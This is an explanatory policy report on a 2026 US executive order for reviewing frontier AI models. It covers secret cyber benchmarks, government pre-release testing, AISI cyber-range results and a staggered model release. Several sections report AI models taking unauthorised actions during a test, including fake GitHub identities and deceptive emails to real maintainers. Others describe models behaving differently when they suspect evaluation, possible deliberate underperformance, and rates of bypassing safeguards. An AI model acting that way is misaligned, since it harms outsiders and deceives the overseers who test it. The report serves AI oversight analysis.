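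Sacks reportedly told Trump that AI companies were already cooperating, and that a federal review could slow innovation and help China. He also passed on industry fears that a voluntary scheme could become mandatory. Gizmodo mentions another explanation from other reports, which could also be true: the most prominent chief executives could not attend, and their companies would have sent more junior people.

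Anonymous White House sources described three camps to Politico. Sacks wanted as little interference with developers as possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's camp wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos, because foreign adversaries might turn them into weapons. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look, and the signed order largely follows their approach.

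The best-documented change is the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. LaCasse found the two versions otherwise almost identical. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes a much larger retreat, in which the White House dropped mandatory review and a formal power to evaluate models, and softened reporting duties. However, Gizmodo quotes a leaked draft and calls the programme in it voluntary. The quoted passage ends with the same words as the signed order's clause against licensing. This makes it doubtful that the White House came close to mandatory testing in May.

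Officials were soon redrafting. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes records that include a version from 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing.

The shorter review could give outside defenders more time with a model before open-weight models catch up. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four months, the low end of AISI's estimate, a 90-day government review could have used up three quarters of that lag before the first outside defender received the model, compared with a quarter for a 30-day review. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the signed order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic also welcomed it.

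### Measured ability and training compute

Earlier rules on frontier models mostly relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same figure to define a frontier model, according to Latham & Watkins. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk".

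A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter and each token of training text, where a token is a word or part of a word:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose one model has 30 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, with a heavy emphasis on finding and exploiting software flaws. A second has a trillion parameters, was trained on 20 trillion tokens, and is excellent at translation but poor at hacking.

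| | Small, very good at hacking | Large, poor at hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Above the EU figure of 10²⁵? | No | Yes |
| Above the 10²⁶ in Executive Order 14110 and SB 53? | No | Yes |
| Covered by a sound test of cyber ability? | Yes | No |

A policy about hacking would get both cases wrong if it used the compute thresholds. The first model is plausible, because a company can train a small model on the answers of a much larger one. A count of the small model's own operations leaves out most of the computing behind its skill. The second case is less clearly a mistake, because the state and European laws also address dangers other than hacking.

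A model must exist before anyone can test it, so a threshold based on ability applies later than one based on compute. By then, the company has already paid for training and may be using the model internally. The test score also depends on how hard the testers try. More attempts, better tools or a better prompt can bring out an ability that a quick test misses, and a company can add such tools after the test without further training.

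Secrecy makes the ability threshold even harder to use, because a developer cannot compare its own results with a threshold it does not know. Latham & Watkins advised companies with strong cyber models to approach the government and ask. There are good reasons to keep the tasks secret, however. Published tasks end up in training data, which inflates later scores, and adversaries would learn from them which attacks worry American officials.

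The same firm expected the federal definition to cover few models beyond those above the compute thresholds. That is plausible as long as hacking skill comes with general progress, as it did in Mythos Preview. But a small model specialised in hacking could meet the definition while staying below the thresholds.

Regulators could combine the two measures by testing every model above a certain amount of compute and covering only those that prove dangerous. The translation model would then be tested once and not covered. The small hacking model would still go untested unless its developer volunteered it, and under Executive Order 14409 the government depends on developers to volunteer in every case.

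### A hypothetical model, step by step

Suppose a company is finishing a model with strong hacking skills in January 2027 and wants to follow the order. The dates are invented.

| Date | Step | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The company's own tests show strong hacking ability | Whether this is strong enough to matter; the threshold is secret and the company has no duty to ask |
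| 11 January | The company asks whether the model is covered | Which office answers, and by when |
| 25 January | The NSA director finds that it is | The reasons, any appeal, and whether the finding survives further training |
| 1 February | The government gets access | Whether officials receive the weights or use the model on the company's servers, and with or without safeguards |
| 20 February | Officials find that the model can break into a common industrial control system | What follows from a bad result |
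| 3 March | The 30 days end and trusted partners get access | How to choose partners, and who prevails in a disagreement |
| 14 April | The company releases the model to everyone | How long the partner stage should last, and which safeguards the public version needs |

The gap on 20 February is the most serious. Officials now know that the model is dangerous, but section 3 only lets them talk to the company and help choose its partners. They can ask for a delay, but the company can decline. To require one, they would have to find authority elsewhere in the law.

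The 30-day limit also covers less of the process than it seems to. In this example, it applies to fewer than a third of the 93 days between the company's first enquiry and the public release. A slow answer in January would delay the release without breaking any rule in the order.

### The August framework

The voluntary framework was supposed to fill many of these gaps. On Monday 3 August, a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline, but would not discuss its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

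The next day, White House staff went through the framework with companies in a closed meeting. Forlini reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended, and other reports say Google did too. Semafor had written that morning that the leading developers had not yet seen the details. The developers may have known the draft but not the final text.

Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the meetings, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They said a model is covered if it is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

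The order covers any model that passes the cyber threshold, with no exception for open-weight models, while the framework reportedly excludes them and disclaims any restriction on them once they are public. The framework's term "national security risks" could also cover more than the order's cyber threshold, such as biological weapons. Nobody has publicly explained how the framework's definition relates to the NSA's benchmark.

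The framework excludes open-weight models, so officials have no agreed way to examine an American one before anyone can download it. The exclusion matters less for Chinese models, whose developers had little reason to join. The framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials told companies at the meeting that they might include open-weight models later, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

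During the review, the models are to stay in high-security environments with detailed records of who uses them, and, according to Axios, "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework goes well beyond the order by restricting a company's internal use of its unreleased model, an area most proposals for regulation have overlooked. The phrase might instead refer to government employees, since the order provides for protection against insider risk.

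Several offices carry out the review together. They prefer to review nearly finished models over early versions. Officials learn more about what users will get by testing a model close to launch, but the developer then has less time to correct any problems they find.

### The dispute over publication

Many people outside government had expected to read the framework, because Trump's order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. But the order does not require the framework to be published. The White House official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone".

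On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release it. They ranged from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right to Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions, but they wanted to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details, partly because Congress was working on its own rules for frontier models.

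The signatories also argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes the same argument. Three large developers helped to shape the text. A smaller company that was not at the meeting has to decide whether to take part without knowing what officials would do with its model or how they would protect it. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source companies were generally left out of the talks, although Forlini's list of attendees at the August meeting includes some smaller companies.

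The commercial effect of this is uncertain. Companies with less advanced models would probably not be covered anyway, and Nolan notes that those trying to catch up might benefit from facing fewer hurdles. Makers of open-weight models worry instead that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The coalition's letter names no company that has lost business this way, so its prediction about the market is harder to support than its complaint about unequal knowledge.

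People familiar with the August meeting told Mitchell that officials defended the secrecy on national security grounds and said the document was still evolving. Officials made the security argument more formally in court. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the nonprofit sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) replied that it was withholding all 60 pages it had found, including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. ONCD wrote that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security".

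The exemptions ONCD claimed for the framework include one for properly classified information. That fits poorly with the official's remark in August, which seemed to treat the document as unclassified. For the legal basis, the government pointed only to the draft order of 24 May, which it is also withholding.

In August Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, suggested a compromise. He said there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Officials could name the office that answers enquiries, set a deadline for replies and explain what access means without revealing any test questions. A list of partners is more sensitive, because attackers could use it to learn who holds a powerful hacking model.

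The framework was probably still secret in early December. The latest firm evidence of its secrecy is ONCD's reply of 30 October, but no publication or court ruling had come to light by 6 December. The White House was more open about a separate voluntary accord on companies' internal controls, which six companies signed in September, and it published the agreed deadlines on 3 December.

### The NSA's double role

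The benchmark would remain secret even if the framework were published, so outsiders would have to trust the NSA's judgement. In October, Mingyan Liu objected in a piece for the Federation of American Scientists that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark contains a mistake, experts outside the process can't notice it. A threshold set too high would let a dangerous model go to partners without review, and one set too low would delay harmless models.

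The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the head of CISA, who might catch some errors. But they need not agree, and their offices did not build the benchmark alone or to check it. The NSA also has its own interest, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones and could use a model that finds unknown flaws.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centres. These are nonprofit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities, experience in AI and cyber security, and working relationships with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose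 models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they authorise cloud services for government use. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and money, but considers this manageable. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

The proposal would answer the security objection by adding a second opinion without making any test public. But the centres Liu has in mind work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be independent of AI companies but less independent of the agency whose work they were checking. Using a centre with another sponsor, or requiring assessors to report to Congress as well, would reduce the problem.

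The auditors in the September accord would have the opposite weakness. They depend on the companies they audit for their fees. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord also concerns the companies' own controls, so the audits would not show whether the NSA had set its threshold in the right place.

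### Ability and obedience

An assessor could make the benchmark more accurate, but it would still measure only what a model can do to computer systems, not whether the model obeys its operators. The order would therefore cover a model that is very good at hacking and always follows its instructions, but not a model with moderate cyber skills that ignores them, even if a company planned to give the latter access to thousands of customers' accounts.

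Cyber tests can expose such disobedience by accident. In July, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations while Britain's AISI was testing their hacking skills, according to Nolan. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on the software platform GitHub and sent deceptive emails to real maintainers. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, so ordinary users might never have seen this behaviour. A benchmark that recorded only whether a model completed its tasks would not detect such actions, and might count tasks completed by forbidden means as successes.

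## Government testing before release

Government researchers in the United States and Britain had already been testing unreleased models for nearly two years when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. In a government test, a state body evaluates a model, usually before release. This gives officials their own evidence about the model, so they don't have to rely only on the developer's account.

### What testers get and what they give back

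Government testers often evaluate a different version of the model from the one customers will use. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If a model refuses a dangerous request, testers learn little about what an attacker could do with it after getting past the refusal.

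Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, including configurations the public could not use, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The researchers also worked with early safeguards and classifier data while looking for ways around the protections.

CAISI can test models in classified settings, where specialists can draw on secret material. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security. NIST gives no standard length for a test. Anthropic has described work on one model's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the executive order allows up to 30 days for a covered model.

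The developer receives the findings and decides what to change. Anthropic adjusted its defences after the tests it described in 2025. A tester who gets a model only after release can still find problems, but too late to improve the safeguards in place at launch. Anthropic did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, so AISI could test it only afterwards.

Testing a model without its safeguards carries risks. In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in such tests. It has since worked on isolating its test systems better and monitoring the models inside them, and argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (AISI, 2026).

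### Dangerous abilities and the safeguards around them

Testers measure what a model can do by switching off its safeguards and giving it difficult tasks. They also test how well the safeguards hold by leaving them on and trying to get dangerous help anyway. Someone deciding on a release needs both results, because the first indicates how much harm a safeguard bypass could cause and the second indicates how easily an attacker could find one.

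Results about safeguards are easy to misread. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber bypass tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose that an attacker makes n attempts, that the model refuses each with probability r, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is then

1 − rⁿ

| Attempts | GPT-6 Astra (r = 0.915) | GPT-5.6 Sol (r = 0.59) |
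|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 41% |
| 3 | 23% | 79% |
| 10 | 59% | over 99% |

On these assumptions, the newer model is far safer against a casual attempt, but a persistent attacker would still succeed more often than not. Real attempts are not independent, however, since variations on the same idea may all fail or all work. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, which could stop an attacker before the tenth attempt.

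Testers also look for a universal bypass, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Finding one proves that the safeguards can fail badly. If testers don't find one, someone with more time or a new idea still may.

### The US testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024, and these led to public reports that November and December. The US and British institutes had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, examining their abilities in biology, cyber security and software development. The American testers also tried known methods of bypassing Claude's built-in safeguards and succeeded in most cases. In the reports, the institutes warned that their time and resources had been limited.

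Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Axios that the existing partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under "updated MOUs". A memorandum of understanding (MOU) records what two parties intend to do and often creates no legal duty. CAISI had renegotiated both MOUs to reflect Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. It can evaluate all five companies' models before and after release and carry out joint research with them.

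NIST mentions no minimum period of access, no penalty for a company that withholds a model, and no power to block a release. It says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". If CAISI finds a serious problem, it can inform the developer and other agencies, but the agreements as NIST describes them leave the launch decision to the company. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that officials were not blocking releases, although their reviews could affect how and when models came out.

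Government testing could have considerable influence over a release even without a veto. A developer that ignored a serious warning would find it hard to justify its decision if the model were later used in an attack. CAISI also shares its work with agencies that have legal powers, so a finding from a voluntary test could lead those agencies to take compulsory measures. That possibility may make companies hesitate to submit their most worrying models, particularly if they cannot predict how officials will respond.

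Anthropic promised more than the public description of the agreements requires. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after its dispute with the government in June, the company offered designated agencies earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. The offer also covers the models' safeguards, and Anthropic staff would work alongside the testers. The company would quickly report serious bypasses of the safeguards and share its fixes for independent testing. These are one company's promises, and Anthropic called for regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

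### AISI's test of the Astra models

The most detailed public account of a recent government test comes from Britain. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish by itself.

Zero Energy is a cyber range that imitates the computer systems of a fictional company with sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Designing, building and securing the range took five months. In earlier ranges, AISI had deliberately left a route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network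 had stronger security controls and no planted route.

Each model started with a connection to the network but no login credentials or internet access. Its task was to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI gave it no further guidance, and nobody helped it during the run.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
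| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, refers to that run, but a typical run took almost three times as long. Some reports compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent on the range, but Thesis9 points out that AISI spent that time building the network, not attacking it. AISI did not publish a time for human attackers.

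GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are good evidence that it succeeds more than three-quarters of the time under the same conditions, but they do not prove that it will always succeed. A model with a true success rate of p would succeed in all 12 runs with probability p¹², which is below 5% for any p under about 0.78. More runs could support a higher figure, but they would not show how the model would do on a different network.

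### Conditions that favoured the models

AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer can do with the models. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-launch version, and that the company then released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for users who wanted broader access.

Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that worked poorly in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. AISI compares the models' position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. In the next version, it plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately.

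The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud services or real users. That gave the models fewer systems to search, but also fewer ways to break in.

Other choices may have made the models look weaker than they are. Better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved their results. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes the models' general abilities, but a live defence team or a correct setup could still have lowered their success rate on this network.

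### Comparison with earlier models and tests

In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network, and it had no active defenders either. Succeeding in every completed run on a harder network less than eight months later is a large advance, but AISI can't say how much harder that network is.

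The three OpenAI models are easier to compare because they were all tested on the same network. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was about 60% lower than GPT-6 Astra's. AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

Irregular, a private security company, had reached a more reassuring conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Differences in the targets or the time allowed may explain the disagreement with AISI, as may the setup error. Irregular also tested evasion, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Evasion matters far more when a security team is watching, so the model's success in Zero Energy may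 not carry over to a well-guarded company.

OpenAI had given both GPT-6.2 models its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", in November. AISI considers its results consistent with that rating, partly because one of OpenAI's criteria is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The NCSC told organisations in response to reassess their resilience.

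AISI has repeatedly had to revise its forecasts. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI had meant the Zero Energy range to stay difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it, so testers need new ranges faster than they can comfortably build them. Running the ranges is cheap by comparison, since all 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would come to about $2,000 at the median cost.

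### What a result can support in a release decision

Success in an ability test is strong evidence of ability, because a model cannot take over a network 12 times by accident. AISI's results would support not releasing GPT-6.2 Astra to the general public without cyber safeguards. They do not show how often the model would succeed against a defended company, or whether the public version is safe. Assessing the public version's safety requires a separate test of the safeguards OpenAI released.

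Tests that find no danger are harder to interpret than tests that find one, because users will have months to find a method that the testers missed. The problem is worse when testers get a model shortly before launch. A short test can justify a delay if it reveals a danger, but finding nothing in a few days is weak grounds for a wide release.

A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example by respecting limits when nobody seems to be watching.

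A model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would, so the figure does not mean that the model misled AISI in 96% of cases. Anthropic used a narrower measure, counting transcripts in which the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The essay's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

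A hypothetical example shows why the size of the effect matters. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model would seriously misbehave in use, and that a sound model always passes the test. If a bad model would misbehave in 60% of tests, a clean result lowers the chance that this one is bad to about 4%. But if a bad model usually recognises the test and misbehaves in only 5% of them, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 9.5%, so officials learn almost nothing from it.

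Bad behaviour in a test is informative even when the model suspects it is being tested. After the July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the original evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, whatever the model writes about being in a simulation. A developer who dismissed it as test behaviour would be relying on the model to recognise the real world correctly, which Mythos 5 had failed to do in July.

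Test awareness affects ability tests less, because recognising a test does not give a model an ability it lacks. The model could in principle hold back, however, and fail a test it was able to pass.

### Who had tested Fable 5

Governments tested Fable 5 before its release on 9 June 2026. Three days later, Anthropic withdrew it under an export-control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists the US government and Britain's AISI among those who had tested the model's safeguards in the preceding weeks. Together with private organisations and Anthropic's own staff, they spent thousands of hours on this work and found no universal bypass.

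The statement does not name the American agency. CAISI is the most likely candidate because it had a testing agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that CAISI researchers had tested both the original safeguards and a strengthened version, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The company did not say whether CAISI had tested the original safeguards before launch or only during the dispute.

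The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, the method was narrow and weaker models could find the same flaws. If so, their result is consistent with the earlier tests, which had looked for much broader failures. But the testers and the officials behind the directive apparently had no agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be to justify a recall. Anthropic has since begun drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass by how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find.

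The public learned of CAISI's favourable assessment of the safeguards only from Anthropic, the company with the most to gain from it. By then, officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its own findings.

### The halt to publications

On 9 June, the day Fable 5 launched, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing its results within the government. Some officials thought the order gave another group work that CAISI already did. The pause had no announced end date, and CAISI had not resumed publishing as of November.

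The officials acted amid growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A detailed test report could show an adversary which model to steal or misuse, which tasks it does best, and what the testers failed to try. Even a success rate alone can help an attacker choose between models. The risk is greatest for a model that is about to go on sale with safeguards nobody has tested for long.

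In a letter on 30 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd accepted that foreign states might steal American technology or sabotage AI systems. But he argued that published findings help other researchers and companies test models, and that CAISI had used its reports to warn American businesses about security weaknesses in the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models.

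Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes and judge how much to trust a result. Readers know about the setup error in Zero Energy because AISI disclosed it. If AISI had told ministers only that the models won every completed run, the result would have sounded stronger than it was.

Testers can avoid much of this conflict by publishing the number of runs, the main conditions and the known errors while withholding test questions and working exploits. They can also delay publication until the developer has fixed the problems they found. CAISI could publish a short statement that it had tested a model's safeguards, for how long and in which month. Such a statement would give an attacker very little help, and it would have cleared up the uncertainty over Fable 5.

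### The testers' independence

CAISI's leadership has changed repeatedly. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, as director and reportedly pushed him out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. Since then the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has also been its acting director. The centre became CAISSI in the autumn. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

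Authority over the centre was moving towards the White House well before it was renamed. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. The administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the change necessary. In November, two former officials described an informal arrangement involving a White House office, which the Associated Press did not name.

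Kratsios and Cairncross also run the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. They would therefore supervise people whose findings could support or undermine their own requests to companies. Critics also worry that officials could soften findings to please the AI industry. Others argue that being close to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It could also help an urgent warning reach someone able to act on it.

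There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISSI finding. But because the centre now publishes nothing, outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone did. The halt to publications and the new reporting line are therefore more worrying together than either is alone.

Private testers face different pressures from government ones. When the evaluator METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in October, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed this at the top of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They added that Anthropic had redacted nothing, that they had changed none of their conclusions, and that they expected different terms in future. This disclosure lets readers take the conflict of interest into account.

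AISI has been open about its own failures, including the July incident, but it too depends on companies to give it models voluntarily, so it has some reason to avoid offending them. A legal right to test models before release would remove that reason, though it would not protect the testers from the government they work for.

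## Trusted partners: who gets a model first and who picks them

A trusted partner is an organisation that may use a model before its general release. Government testers also get models early, but to evaluate them, while partners usually use them to find and fix flaws in software they run or maintain. Executive Order 14409 uses the term but sets no conditions for it, so who counts as a trusted partner depends on who draws up the list.

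There are three ways to draw it up, and they differ in who can keep a customer out.

| Arrangement | What officials do | Who can exclude a customer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer picks alone | Nothing | The developer | Project Glasswing, April 2026 |
| Developer picks and informs the government | Receive the names and perhaps comment | The developer | GPT-5.6, as OpenAI described it in public |
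| Government approves each customer | Accept or refuse each name | The developer or the government | GPT-5.6, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it to staff |

When officials are slow to answer, a developer that only has to inform them can give customers access anyway, but one that needs their approval for each customer has to wait.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had been discussing the release of GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Two White House offices, ONCD and OSTP, then asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners while officials worked out how to test new models. An unnamed source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

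OpenAI's own results were milder. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview on one test of exploit writing. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but never produced a complete exploit by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical". The company said such tests can't cover every way of combining a model with other tools, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

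On Wednesday 24 June, Altman told staff about the limited preview. According to The Information, he said the government had asked for it and that agreeing was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. The same day, he spoke with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. In a memo on Thursday, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later".

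OpenAI announced the preview on Friday, writing that it was starting, at the government's request, with partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", and that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. Roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name, had access at first, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026), an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast.

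### "Shared with" or "approved by"

The announcement and the memo describe different powers. Sharing a customer list with officials gives them information, while requiring their approval for each customer gives them a veto. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report a description from OpenAI that falls somewhere between the two, in which the company shared names and the government gave feedback. They also write that the government had to clear customers before those customers could use the model.

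These accounts are consistent if OpenAI submitted names, waited for an answer and left out anyone officials objected to. In that case the public wording was accurate but omitted the most important part, which was the officials' approval. Altman's memo is probably more reliable, because he wrote it for employees who would have to explain the wait to customers and so had good reason to be exact. Press reports from that week also describe approval.

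The White House disagreed. When Axios reported in July that OpenAI had received a "green light" for the wider launch, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". None of these accounts identifies a customer the government rejected, though such a case would settle the question.

### What happened during the 13 days

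CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On the evening of 7 July, the company announced a public launch for that Thursday and began to widen the preview worldwide. The launch went ahead on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The general public got access 13 days after the first partners.

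It is uncertain whether the model changed in the meantime. Altman said on launch day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but he gave no details (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). He could have meant changes to the model, its safeguards, customer vetting or the launch plan. Nextgov asked OpenAI for more information before the launch and got no answer (*OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released*, 2026).

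OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report from launch day, doesn't resolve this either. It says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models, but a comparison with older models can't show what OpenAI improved between 26 June and 9 July. The report also says the automated search for safeguard bypasses used more than 700,000 hours of computing on AI chips, the same figure as in the June announcement. Either the search had grown little since June or OpenAI had not updated the number.

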